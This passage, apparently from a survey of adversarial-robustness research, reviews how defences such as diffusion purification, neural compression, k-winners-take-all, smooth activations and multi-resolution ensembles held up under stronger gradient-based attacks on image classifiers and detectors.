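Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which makes it short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Its gradients are approximate but guide the attack well, and the attack is still tested against the full defence. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, then computed exact gradients using gradient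 checkpointing, which saves the image and the random noise at each reverse step. Working backwards, the method recomputes one step at a time and applies the chain rule, so the graphics processor never has to hold the full calculation in memory.

The table compares tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with the same classifier architecture.

| Test | Gradients | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
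| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | BPDA with averaging | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | PGD with averaging | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD with averaging | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | APGD with averaging, one purification per prediction | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | APGD with averaging, 50 purifications per prediction | 42.75% |

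Most of the drop in DiffPure's measured robustness came from replacing the adjoint gradients, and exact gradients lowered robustness by only a few more points. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure still has considerable robustness under the strongest of these attacks, but far less than the adversarially trained networks it had seemed to beat.

BPDA was the weakest attack tested, although it had broken PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much each purifier changes a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression change it little, so BPDA can reasonably approximate them with the identity function. Diffusion makes larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation is less accurate. The paper also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original input and more often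 suppress or redirect the perturbation.

Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. GDMP steers the reverse process towards the input image to preserve its content. Its robust accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06%. Without the steering, it kept 38.44%. The steering probably helps to restore the perturbation, because it steers towards the attacked image. An energy-based purifier moves an image step by step towards higher probability under a learned model. Du and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of one such purifier to 6.08%.

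Nie and colleagues reported that purification improved an adversarially trained classifier. But Lee and Kim found that, under their stronger attack, purification at the same noise level reduced one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

### The role of randomness

DiffPure uses randomness in both its forward and reverse processes. When Nie and colleagues made the reverse process deterministic, accuracy on clean images rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examined this dependence on randomness with deterministic white-box attacks. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to evade effective attack directions and have little ability to remove perturbations. As a remedy, it proposes including adversarial perturbations in the diffusion model's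 training.

To reduce the effect of chance in a single purification, Du and colleagues averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications of each image, which makes the prediction nearly deterministic. Accuracy on clean images rose from 89.00% to 93.33%, while robust accuracy fell from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging removes lucky correct predictions as well as unlucky errors, so only about three points of the robust accuracy came from luck.

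Random predictions can also make an attack look too strong. DiffPure's published robust accuracy against *DiffAttack*, a 2023 attack, was 46.88%, but Du and colleagues measured 55.49% with their own procedure. They warn against stopping at the first random draw that fools the classifier.

### Improved purifiers and a different kind of attack

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger defence that purifies an image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, compared with 66.01% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet at 4/255, its accuracy was 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training.

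The lead is uncertain because the ImageNet attack took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested their defence only with the attack that had broken its predecessor, rather than designing a new one for it. Räber and colleagues ran a small test of the defence, in which PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to around 20%.

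Kassis and co-workers introduced the DiffBreak attack in 2025. *TARO* (2026) describes it as making smooth, low-frequency changes, limited by a measure of perceptual similarity instead of an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget. These changes resemble natural variation in images, so diffusion models have difficulty removing them. The attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10.

This result weakens the broader claim that purification protects against unseen attacks. Nie and colleagues based that claim partly on DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy against an attack that shifts pixels slightly, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. The result does not contradict DiffPure's ℓ∞ figures, since the attacker has a different budget.

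*TARO* proposes a purifier and reports that it remains substantially more robust to DiffBreak. The purifier also withstood perturbations computed on the DiffPure version, but this is weaker evidence because a transfer attack isn't aimed at the new defence.

Exact gradients require substantial computing resources, which still affects how researchers test new purifiers. *NADD* (2026) acknowledges that adjoint gradients are inexact but uses them where it cannot compute full ones. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 66.23% over three norms under attacks based on BPDA. DiffPure had kept more than 80% robust accuracy under BPDA. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also relies on BPDA, and limits the attack to eight random draws per step to save computation. These defences may be robust, but such tests cannot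 show that they are. *ADBM* (2024) had already used checkpointing to attack DiffPure with full gradients.

### Neural compression

A neural compression model can replace an image with a similar one using much less computation. Its encoder turns the image into a compact code, and its decoder reconstructs an image from the code. Some models are trained only to minimise distortion, the difference between the reconstruction and the original. Others are also trained for realism, so that reconstructions are hard to distinguish from natural images, even if the decoder has to generate details that the code doesn't contain, such as the texture of leaves.

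Räber and colleagues placed several compression models in front of ImageNet classifiers. One of them, Hyperprior, appeared almost immune to attack. A ResNet-50 behind it had 79.20% accuracy on clean images and 78.92% under 400 steps of white-box PGD at 4/255. At 16/255, accuracy was still 77.84%.

To check for gradient masking, they replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector and ran the attack again. Accuracy was 79.22% at 4/255 and 76.58% at 16/255, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. They then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used its gradients for BPDA. With ten steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.98% at 4/255.

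Hyperprior was the only model in the 400-step test that did not fail at large perturbation budgets. JPEG compression, made differentiable with a smooth approximation, kept only 0.26% accuracy at 4/255. Repeated compression and decompression had also looked robust in earlier work, but accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker computed gradients through fewer cycles than the defence used.

Realism did make a difference in CRDR, a compression model whose adjustable realism allowed a comparison within a single design. Its accuracy on clean images was 46.14% at low realism and 62.02% at high realism. The next table shows its robust accuracy at 4/255 as the number of PGD steps increased.

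| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Räber and colleagues give two explanations for the realistic version's greater robustness. Realistic reconstructions have fewer artefacts, so they stay closer to the images the classifier was trained on, and their invented details can obscure the perturbation. The realistic version's higher clean accuracy supports the first explanation. However, clean accuracy cannot account for the whole difference, because after 400 steps the realistic version still correctly classified 31% of the images it had originally got right, compared with 17% for the other version.

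Comparisons between different models are less clear. HiFiC, a realistic counterpart of Hyperprior, kept 11.83% at 4/255 under the strongest attack tried. ELIC, which does not aim for realism, kept 16.43%. Realism is therefore not the only property that matters, although Räber and colleagues claim that only realistic models offer meaningful robustness.

They also argue that realism does not work by masking gradients. Under 400-step PGD, the accuracy of both CRDR versions fell close to zero at 16/255, as expected when the attack has useful gradients. Their loss surfaces were equally uneven, at about six times the unevenness of the classifier alone. Some masking remains, since at 8/255 the realistic version's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 23.92%, while gradients from another realism setting reduced it to 21.18%.

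The number of attack steps matters more for judging CRDR as a defence. Räber and colleagues compare its 35.88% after ten steps with the 42.15% that Lee and Kim reported for diffusion, and call their robustness comparable. After 400 steps, CRDR's figure falls to little more than half its ten-step value, well below adversarial training. The diffusion result came from a 20-step attack, so it could also fall with more steps. CRDR's clearest advantage is speed. It processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while the diffusion defence took more than an hour.

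Realistic images can still get the wrong label, as the on-manifold examples from Defense-GAN show. This is a reason to doubt Räber and colleagues' suggestion that perfectly realistic reconstruction would be an ideal defence because it would project every input onto the set of natural images. They themselves observe that attacks on realistic models can change the invented details while the image still looks natural. When they placed CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

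## Discontinuous, sparse and smooth activation functions

Purifiers and compression models process inputs before they reach a classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. A designer can instead change the activation function, the nonlinear step that a layer applies to its weighted sums. Most networks use ReLU, which is continuous but has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Some researchers have made the function discontinuous so that gradients stop being useful, while others have removed the kink, which makes gradients more useful to both the attacker and the designer.

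### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy gradients. They thought eliminating adversarial images might conflict with high accuracy, so they looked for a network whose adversarial images would be "evasive rather than eliminated". Their activation function, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They set k to a fixed fraction γ of the layer's size, mostly 0.1 or 0.2, and ranked all the outputs of a convolutional layer together.

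In a layer of four units with k = 2 and outputs of 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, the function keeps the first two outputs. A unit in the next layer that gives the four outputs weights of 1, 4, −4 and 1 then receives 3.00 + 8.04 = 11.04. If a tiny change to the image lowers the second output to 2.00 and raises the third to 2.01, the function keeps the third instead of the second, and the same unit receives 3.00 − 8.04 = −5.04. ReLU would pass all four outputs, and the sum would move only from 3.54 to 3.46.

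Just before the swap, the gradient depends only on the first two units, so the attacker cannot tell from it that the third is about to replace the second. ReLU units also switch on and off, but their output is zero when they switch, so it does not jump. A k-WTA unit's output jumps between zero and the value of the k-th largest output. Lowering γ raises that value and makes the jumps larger.

Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer with random weights, a smaller change in its input is enough to alter the set of winners when the layer is wider. A swap in an early layer also changes the input to later layers and can cause more swaps there. They argue that training still works because different training images activate nearly separate sets of units in a wide layer, so each weight update swaps the winners for only a few images. Training was slow below γ = 0.2, and they had to start with a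 larger γ and reduce it in small steps.

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against several attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them. Without adversarial training, this was 0.0% for ReLU and 13.1% for k-WTA with γ = 0.1. With adversarial training, replacing ReLU with k-WTA raised it from 43.6% to 50.7% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 78.9%. They argued that BPDA would fail because nobody knew of a smooth approximation to a k-WTA network, and because any approximation's errors would accumulate across layers.

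They also reported that white-box attacks did better than transfer attacks, even when the transferred perturbations came from an independently trained copy of the network. This is expected, but both attacks may still have missed most adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues note that two copies trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally. They estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

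Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD on the released networks for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original test. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. They then moved an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct logit and the next highest. Within a 0.1% change to the input, the gap stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, so the gradient at any point describes only the plateau around that point.

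They solved this by estimating the slope over a much wider area. At each of 100 steps, they drew 20,000 random points around the image, in opposite pairs x + δ and x − δ, with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel, and averaged the results into one direction. This reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

The description leaves some doubt about what they averaged. The printed formula uses the gradients at the random points, but the surrounding text proposes a black-box attack that compares values of the loss. These calculations differ on a surface of plateaus, because averaging the plateaus' slopes leaves out the jumps between them, while differences in the loss include those jumps. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats the attack as white-box with a special averaging technique, and says that Tramèr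 and colleagues suggested a query-based attack but did not test it. On either reading, nearly every test image had an adversarial version within the original budget.

The combination with adversarial training did the most harm, since the adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6%. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the discontinuities can also create new adversarial images, since a large jump in the logits may change the label where an ordinary network would be confidently right.

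### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training uses gradients twice in every step, first to compute the perturbation and then to update the weights. If masking the gradient harms this training, improving the gradient might help. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea. Cihang Xie, the first author, had earlier proposed the random resizing and padding that the 2018 re-test defeated.

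They blamed the kink in ReLU. A unit whose weighted sum is −0.01 outputs zero and has a slope of zero, so the gradient gives no sign that a rise of 0.02 would switch it on. At +0.01 the slope is already 1. Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth curve called parametric softplus:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)), with slope 1/(1 + exp(−αx))

With α = 10, the slope is 0.48 at −0.01 and 0.52 at +0.01, so a unit close to switching on already contributes to the gradient. At −0.5, the slope is below 0.01, and the curve is practically the same as ReLU.

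Their first experiment kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the smooth slope only in the backward pass. This let them improve the gradient for the attack, the weight updates, or both. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against single-step PGD at 4/255 and tested it against 200-step PGD. In the last two rows of the table, a smooth function replaces ReLU in both passes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
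|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU, smooth slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

The smooth slope made the attack stronger, lowering an undefended ReLU network's accuracy under one PGD step from 16.9% to 12.9%. More computation did not have the same effect as better gradients. Training against two PGD steps raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

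Using parametric softplus in the forward pass too raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies x by sigmoid(x), did best. Unlike ReLU, SiLU gives small nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which might have caused the improvement. To test this, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs and curves gradually upwards for positive ones. It still gave most of the improvement.

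They also varied a parameter of ELU, another activation function, which is smooth when the parameter is 1 and has an increasingly sharp kink above that. Robust accuracy fell from about 41% at 1 to 33.2% at 2, while a related function that stays smooth at every setting lost at most 0.5 points. This supports the argument, but raising the parameter also changes ELU's slope. Just below zero, the slope is twice as steep at 2 as at 1, and a steeper slope magnifies perturbations.

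Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains. The networks that used the smooth slope only during training are ordinary ReLU networks at test time, so nothing in their design could hide gradients from an attacker. They were more robust because training found better weights. The fully smooth networks give an attacker better gradients than the ReLU baseline does, so if PGD overstates robustness here, it more likely does so for the baseline.

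Xie and colleagues also tested the SiLU network against attacks of varying strength. Its accuracy was 48.7% under 5 PGD steps, 43.7% under 10, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had nearly converged. Doubling the maximum perturbation to 8/255 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack always succeeded. The ImageNet tests did not include AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so the absolute accuracies may be somewhat too high.

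With a much larger network, EfficientNet-L1, smooth adversarial training reached 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, compared with 72.7% and 47.0% for the best earlier result. The earlier network already used softplus, which is also smooth, so this lead is weak evidence for the benefit of smoothness. Xie and colleagues attribute it to SiLU and the stronger architecture. The ResNet-50 with SiLU provides better evidence, since it beat a ReLU network three times as deep, which had 39.4% robust accuracy. Enlarging the input from 224 to 380 pixels per side also raised the SiLU network's robust accuracy, to 44.1%. Like the ImageNet experiment of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this is evidence that adversarially trained networks can benefit from larger photographs.

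The effect is smaller and less consistent on CIFAR-10. When Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack, softplus raised robust accuracy over ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU raised it by 0.7. SiLU, which has a similar curve to GELU and was the best function on ImageNet, made the network significantly worse, as did ELU. SiLU also increased the error on the training images by 4.1% and ELU by 10.6%, so the problem lay in the training and not in a stronger test. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports small gains over ReLU for GELU and SiLU on CIFAR-10 and a small loss for ELU.

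Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in other training settings. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) describes a separate study that varied the learning-rate schedule, early stopping, batch size and other choices in adversarial training. The study confirmed an advantage for a smooth activation, but also found that adversarial training benefits from stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than ordinary training. An activation function tested at settings tuned for another may therefore look worse than it is. Smoothness mattered far more for the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which almost failed on a ReLU network.

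### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* starts from a network that is already adversarially trained and adds an operator to its activation functions, without training the network again. For each channel of a layer, the designer measures the mean and standard deviation of the feature values on the training images. The operator then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself and leaves the others alone:

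output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and a otherwise

Here a is the feature value, μ is the channel's mean, and the threshold T is a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. The operator removes small variations around the mean, on the assumption that they carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. Removing them should hardly change clean accuracy, and a perturbation then has to push a feature past the threshold to have any effect.

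The operator shares rounding's weakness of enlarging small changes that cross a threshold. With a mean of 1.00 and a threshold of 0.20, values of 0.90 and 1.15 both become 1.00. But 1.19 also becomes 1.00 while 1.21 stays as it is, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.21. The slope is zero within the threshold, which removes part of the signal that a gradient attack follows.

The first version of the paper claimed new records on RobustBench under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% on CIFAR-10 and negligibly, from 59.56% to 59.64%, on ImageNet. The paper acknowledges that the operator masks gradients, and adds tests with Square Attack and its own adaptive attack.

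RobustBench reports that APGD with BPDA pushed two later MeanSparse networks slightly below the networks they were built on. BPDA suits this operator well because the operator never moves a feature by more than T, so the identity function approximates it closely on the backward pass. The same attack reduced the first CIFAR-10 record from 72.08% to 68.94%, about two points below the network without the operator. These small deficits remove the evidence that the operator helps on these datasets, but they do not prove that it does harm, because not all the base networks have been tested with an equally tailored attack.

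### Spiking networks

Spiking networks are discontinuous, and researchers have often described them as inherently robust. Jiang and colleagues repeat this view, but their measurements give it little support when the attacker uses surrogate gradients.

Besides their own regulariser, they tested five earlier defences for spiking classifiers on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, all five had more than 90% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to between 11.5% and 31.7% under a single FGSM step, and to between 0.08% and 8.55% under PGD, with three of the five below 1%. With adversarial training, the same five had between 23.0% and 29.5% accuracy under PGD. Most of the measured robustness therefore came from adversarial training, and all-or-nothing firing contributed little on its own.

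The preceding tests all concern classifiers. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and give each box a label and a confidence. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that rewards boxes with the correct position and label. Their main attack used ten-step PGD to lower the sum of all the confidences, and was therefore designed to make detections disappear.

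Three of the four spiking detectors stopped reporting objects under attack, as conventional ones did. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its detections at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong, and its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A monitor that raises an alarm when a detector stops reporting objects would miss this failure, which matters because the four detectors are meant for autonomous driving.

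Kang and Baek suggest that the cause may be the kind of computation. EMS-YOLO is the only one of the four detectors that uses binary spikes, needs no multiplication, and avoids dense matrix operations, as energy-efficient brain-inspired chips require. With only one such detector, they cannot separate the effect of this combination from that of the model's other peculiarities, and they describe the link as an observation, not a causal claim.

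Another problem is that the attack seems to have been poorly optimised. The table shows its effect on EMS-YOLO as shares of the original detections and mAP.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Detections removed | mAP lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

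The ten-step attack removed far fewer detections at 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger budget should never weaken an attack. With more steps and an adaptive step size, the share removed rose to 89.0%, close to the usual pattern in which detections vanish. The surviving boxes therefore partly reflect the short attack's failure to meet its objective, but the wrong boxes it produced are real and would still mislead a car.

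These figures also do not measure the worst case for accuracy. APGD removed more detections than ten-step PGD but left a slightly higher mAP, 0.056 compared with 0.042. In the terms of Tramèr and colleagues, the loss is not consistent with the goal of lowering mAP. An attack designed to cause wrong positions and labels might reduce the accuracy of all four detectors further.

Kang and Baek deny that masked gradients explain their result. They note that perturbations transferred from other models had almost no effect on EMS-YOLO, while direct attacks did great damage. This shows that the surrogate gradients carry useful information, but transfer between such different models is a weak attack, so its failure does not show that the gradients lead to the worst perturbations. They also tried an attack that disturbs the neurons' membrane potentials as well. It increased the loss of mAP on EMS-YOLO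 from 92.0% to 94.4% and changed the results on the other three models by at most 0.5 points. The extra loss on EMS-YOLO is about 0.013 mAP, while clean mAP alone varied by up to 0.03 between runs, so repeated runs are needed to confirm that EMS-YOLO is more sensitive to this attack.

None of the defences tested restored EMS-YOLO's accuracy. The best of ten input filters, JPEG compression, raised its mAP under attack to 0.249, less than half the clean value. Adversarial training reduced clean mAP from 0.59 to 0.16 over 20 epochs, while mAP under PGD rose from 0.05 to 0.13 and then fell to 0.08. The training used subsets of only 2,000 images, so it is a limited test of adversarial training. One of the other spiking detectors became more robust under the same procedure but lost some clean accuracy.

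All detector results come from one dataset of ordinary photographs, mostly from its first 1,000 validation images. Kang and Baek leave several tests for later work: the complete AutoAttack suite, black-box attacks that query the model, attacks in the physical world, and input from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Attacks that query the model are the most important omission for spiking networks, because they do not depend on the choice of surrogate gradient.

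## Multi-resolution inputs and filter ensembles

Stochastic activation pruning makes random choices, and k-winners-take-all ranks a layer's outputs and keeps the highest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) use both randomness and ranking in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They give a classifier several noisy copies of each image and combine the predictions of its layers by rank. They reported robust accuracy close to that of the best adversarially trained networks, without adversarial training.

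### Copies at several resolutions

The design imitates the eye, which never works from a single still frame. Small involuntary movements called microsaccades keep shifting the image on the retina, and larger movements bring an object into regions with lower resolution and weaker colour vision. The standard explanation for microsaccades is that they stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision more robust. They imitate these movements on CIFAR images as follows:

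1. Shrink the image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, enlarge each version back to 32 × 32, and keep a copy at the original resolution.
2. Add random noise to all four copies, shift each by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Stack the copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3, and train a network to classify the stack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also describe the stack as reducing the input dimension available to the attacker. However, the stack includes the full-resolution copy, so the network still receives all 3,072 original values, and nothing in the design makes it rely more on the coarse copies. Shrinking removes fine patterns only from the small copies, where a perturbation that alternates between +8/255 and −8/255 from pixel to pixel averages out to zero. Robustness also depended heavily on training. Networks trained at high learning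 rates could be accurate on clean images, but only those trained at low rates also resisted the attacks, and robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

### Combining the layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan then trained a linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. When they attacked the final layer of a ResNet-152 at 8/255, most of the earlier layers still predicted the correct class. Attacks on early or middle layers also fooled mainly the layers near the target. This resembles a failed transfer attack, with layers in place of separate models. These attacks each targeted one layer, so they don't show whether a single perturbation could fool all of them.

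Averaging the layers' logits would let an attacker win by pushing a single layer to an extreme value. The combination rule, CrossMax, borrows from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid cannot set the price. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that every layer's favourite class scores 0. If a₍ₖ₎(c) is the k-th highest of the resulting values for class c, the class's final score is

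score(c) = a₍ₖ₎(c) − a₍₁₎(c)

They set k to 3 for the layers of one network, and used the median for networks of equal quality.

Suppose three predictors give logits for cat and dog of (4, 1), (3, 1) and, after an attack on the third, (0, 20). Averaging the logits gives 2.3 for cat and 7.3 for dog, so the ensemble predicts dog. Subtracting each predictor's larger logit from both of its logits leaves 0, 0 and −20 for cat, and −3, −2 and 0 for dog. The medians are then 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the ensemble predicts cat, as the two unaffected predictors do.

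The table shows results for ResNet-152 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. The most robust classifier combines three networks, each of which combines its own layers.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attacked images, classified again | Accuracy after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stacked input only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, layers combined | 87.1% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
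| CIFAR-10, three networks combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100, stacked input only | 65.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100, layers combined | 65.7% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, three networks combined | 67.7% | 48.2% | 37.3% |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's main claims are the figures in the middle column, 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The leading RobustBench networks had 73.71% and 42.67% at the time, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed rough parity on CIFAR-10 and a lead of 5 points on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training with FGSM raised their figures to 78% and 51%.

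The middle column retests the classifier, with new random noise, on the attack's final images. The last column appears to count an image as lost if either attack succeeded, and by that count the CIFAR-100 classifier is behind the leader. That count may understate robustness by including attacks that succeeded through a lucky noise draw. The headline figure errs towards overstating robustness, because an attack that stops after one success may leave a perturbation that rarely works again. The CIFAR-10 figures for ResNet-152 come from only 128 images, which gives the 72% a standard error of about 4 points.

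### The re-evaluation and the reply

Jie Zhang and co-authors re-tested the design in November 2024. They traced its severe gradient masking to its randomness and its method of combining predictions.

An attacker can deal with the randomness by averaging gradients over many passes, as with earlier random defences. CrossMax causes a different problem because, in the formula above, a class's score depends at any moment on only two of the 54 layers a ResNet-152 has to combine, the ones ranked first and k-th. As the attack raises one layer's value, another takes its place in the ranking and the gradient changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves described this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". They also tried the formula's two subtractions in both orders on an ensemble of ten networks. One order gave 22% robust accuracy at 4/255 and the other 0%, compared with 4%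 for no subtraction. They concluded from a similar comparison that the rule was very likely not masking gradients, but a large gain from rearranging the outputs of unchanged networks is a reason to suspect that it was.

According to the first version of the re-evaluation, standard adaptive techniques left the defence with 1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, where it had started at 48%, and with 4% on CIFAR-10, where it had started at 62%. The 1% and 4% figures are wrong for the stated perturbation budget of 8/255. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation reached about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could grow to 160/255. Zhang confirmed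 the error, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly. The revised version, which has a new title, reports 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and co-authors had attacked a simpler public demonstration of the defence. Fort ran his own correctly bounded attack on a stronger version that used all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He called this non-trivial, which is fair, since an undefended network would have almost none. But it is less than half of the original 48% and far below what adversarial training achieves. The defence therefore fails less severely than Zhang and co-authors' result suggested, but the original claim still does not hold.

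### Whether readable gradients show robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also supported their design by showing that attacks on it produced recognisable changes, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. Over 400 gradient steps, a pear became two apples, a cloud became a snowy mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky as it was changed into a dinosaur. Starting from plain grey, the same procedure produced images of the target classes. They proposed an *Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis*, which holds that a model will be robust if adversarial attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

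Those demonstrations allowed changes of up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit. They show where the gradient leads over a long path, but an unreadable perturbation could still exist much closer to the image. If the gradient is a poor guide to nearby errors, pictures made by following it cannot reveal them.

Another experiment in the same paper weakens the hypothesis further. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked undefended ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models, but built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and added random noise and shifts during the attack. The resulting images were again recognisable, including a portrait of Isaac Newton that turned into one of Albert Einstein. The models were as fragile as before, so the readability came from the attack method. Their defended classifier also uses multiple resolutions, noise and shifts, so it would tend to produce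 readable gradients whether or not it was robust.

AutoAttack almost completely defeated the RobustBench entry trained to have natural-looking input gradients. This is further evidence that readable gradients don't show that a network is robust. Robust networks often have them, but they are too easy to produce in other ways.

In his reply, Fort makes a related argument about the attacks that succeed. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two images altered by his bounded attack. The model classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and most people agreed with it when given a short list of classes. If a perturbation changes what an image shows, it is unfair to count the model's answer as an error, which is the objection Ross and Doshi-Velez raised about redrawn digits. But two chosen images are little evidence of how often this happens at 8/255. Fort also doesn't report how people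 classified the unaltered versions, and CIFAR images are so small that some are ambiguous even before an attack.

### Front ends that can be differentiated

The resolution stack feeds a network that trains on it. It takes less compute to freeze an already trained classifier and train only a small network that processes the image first. This small network need not include rounding, compression or any other operation that breaks gradients, so gradient masking might seem unlikely.

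In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) used a front end made of a convolutional denoiser with a skip connection, which adds the input to the output and normally helps gradients flow. They trained it on adversarial images for one epoch or less, at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. A 50-step PGD attack with five restarts then lowered accuracy by only a few points, while a variant of BPDA succeeded almost every time.

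Attacks that use only the model's scores were partly effective against a single front end. Boytsov and colleagues defeated these attacks by picking one of three defended models at random for each prediction. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends, this ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. They presented the result as a warning about automatic tests, not as a defence.

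### DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, propose a similar defence that places four small filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. Each filter applies two 3 × 3 convolutions with a ReLU between them and adds the result to the original image. They argue that earlier random defences failed because their versions had similar gradients, so an attacker who averaged over them found a direction that worked on all of them. They call this similarity *gradient consensus* and measure it between two filters by the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones.

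The training loss has four terms. One keeps clean images correctly classified through every filter, and another trains the filters on perturbations computed for the classifier without a filter. The other two penalise similarity between the filters' derivatives and between the derivatives of the classifier's logits taken through each filter. The full derivative matrices would take too much computation, so training compares them along a few random directions.

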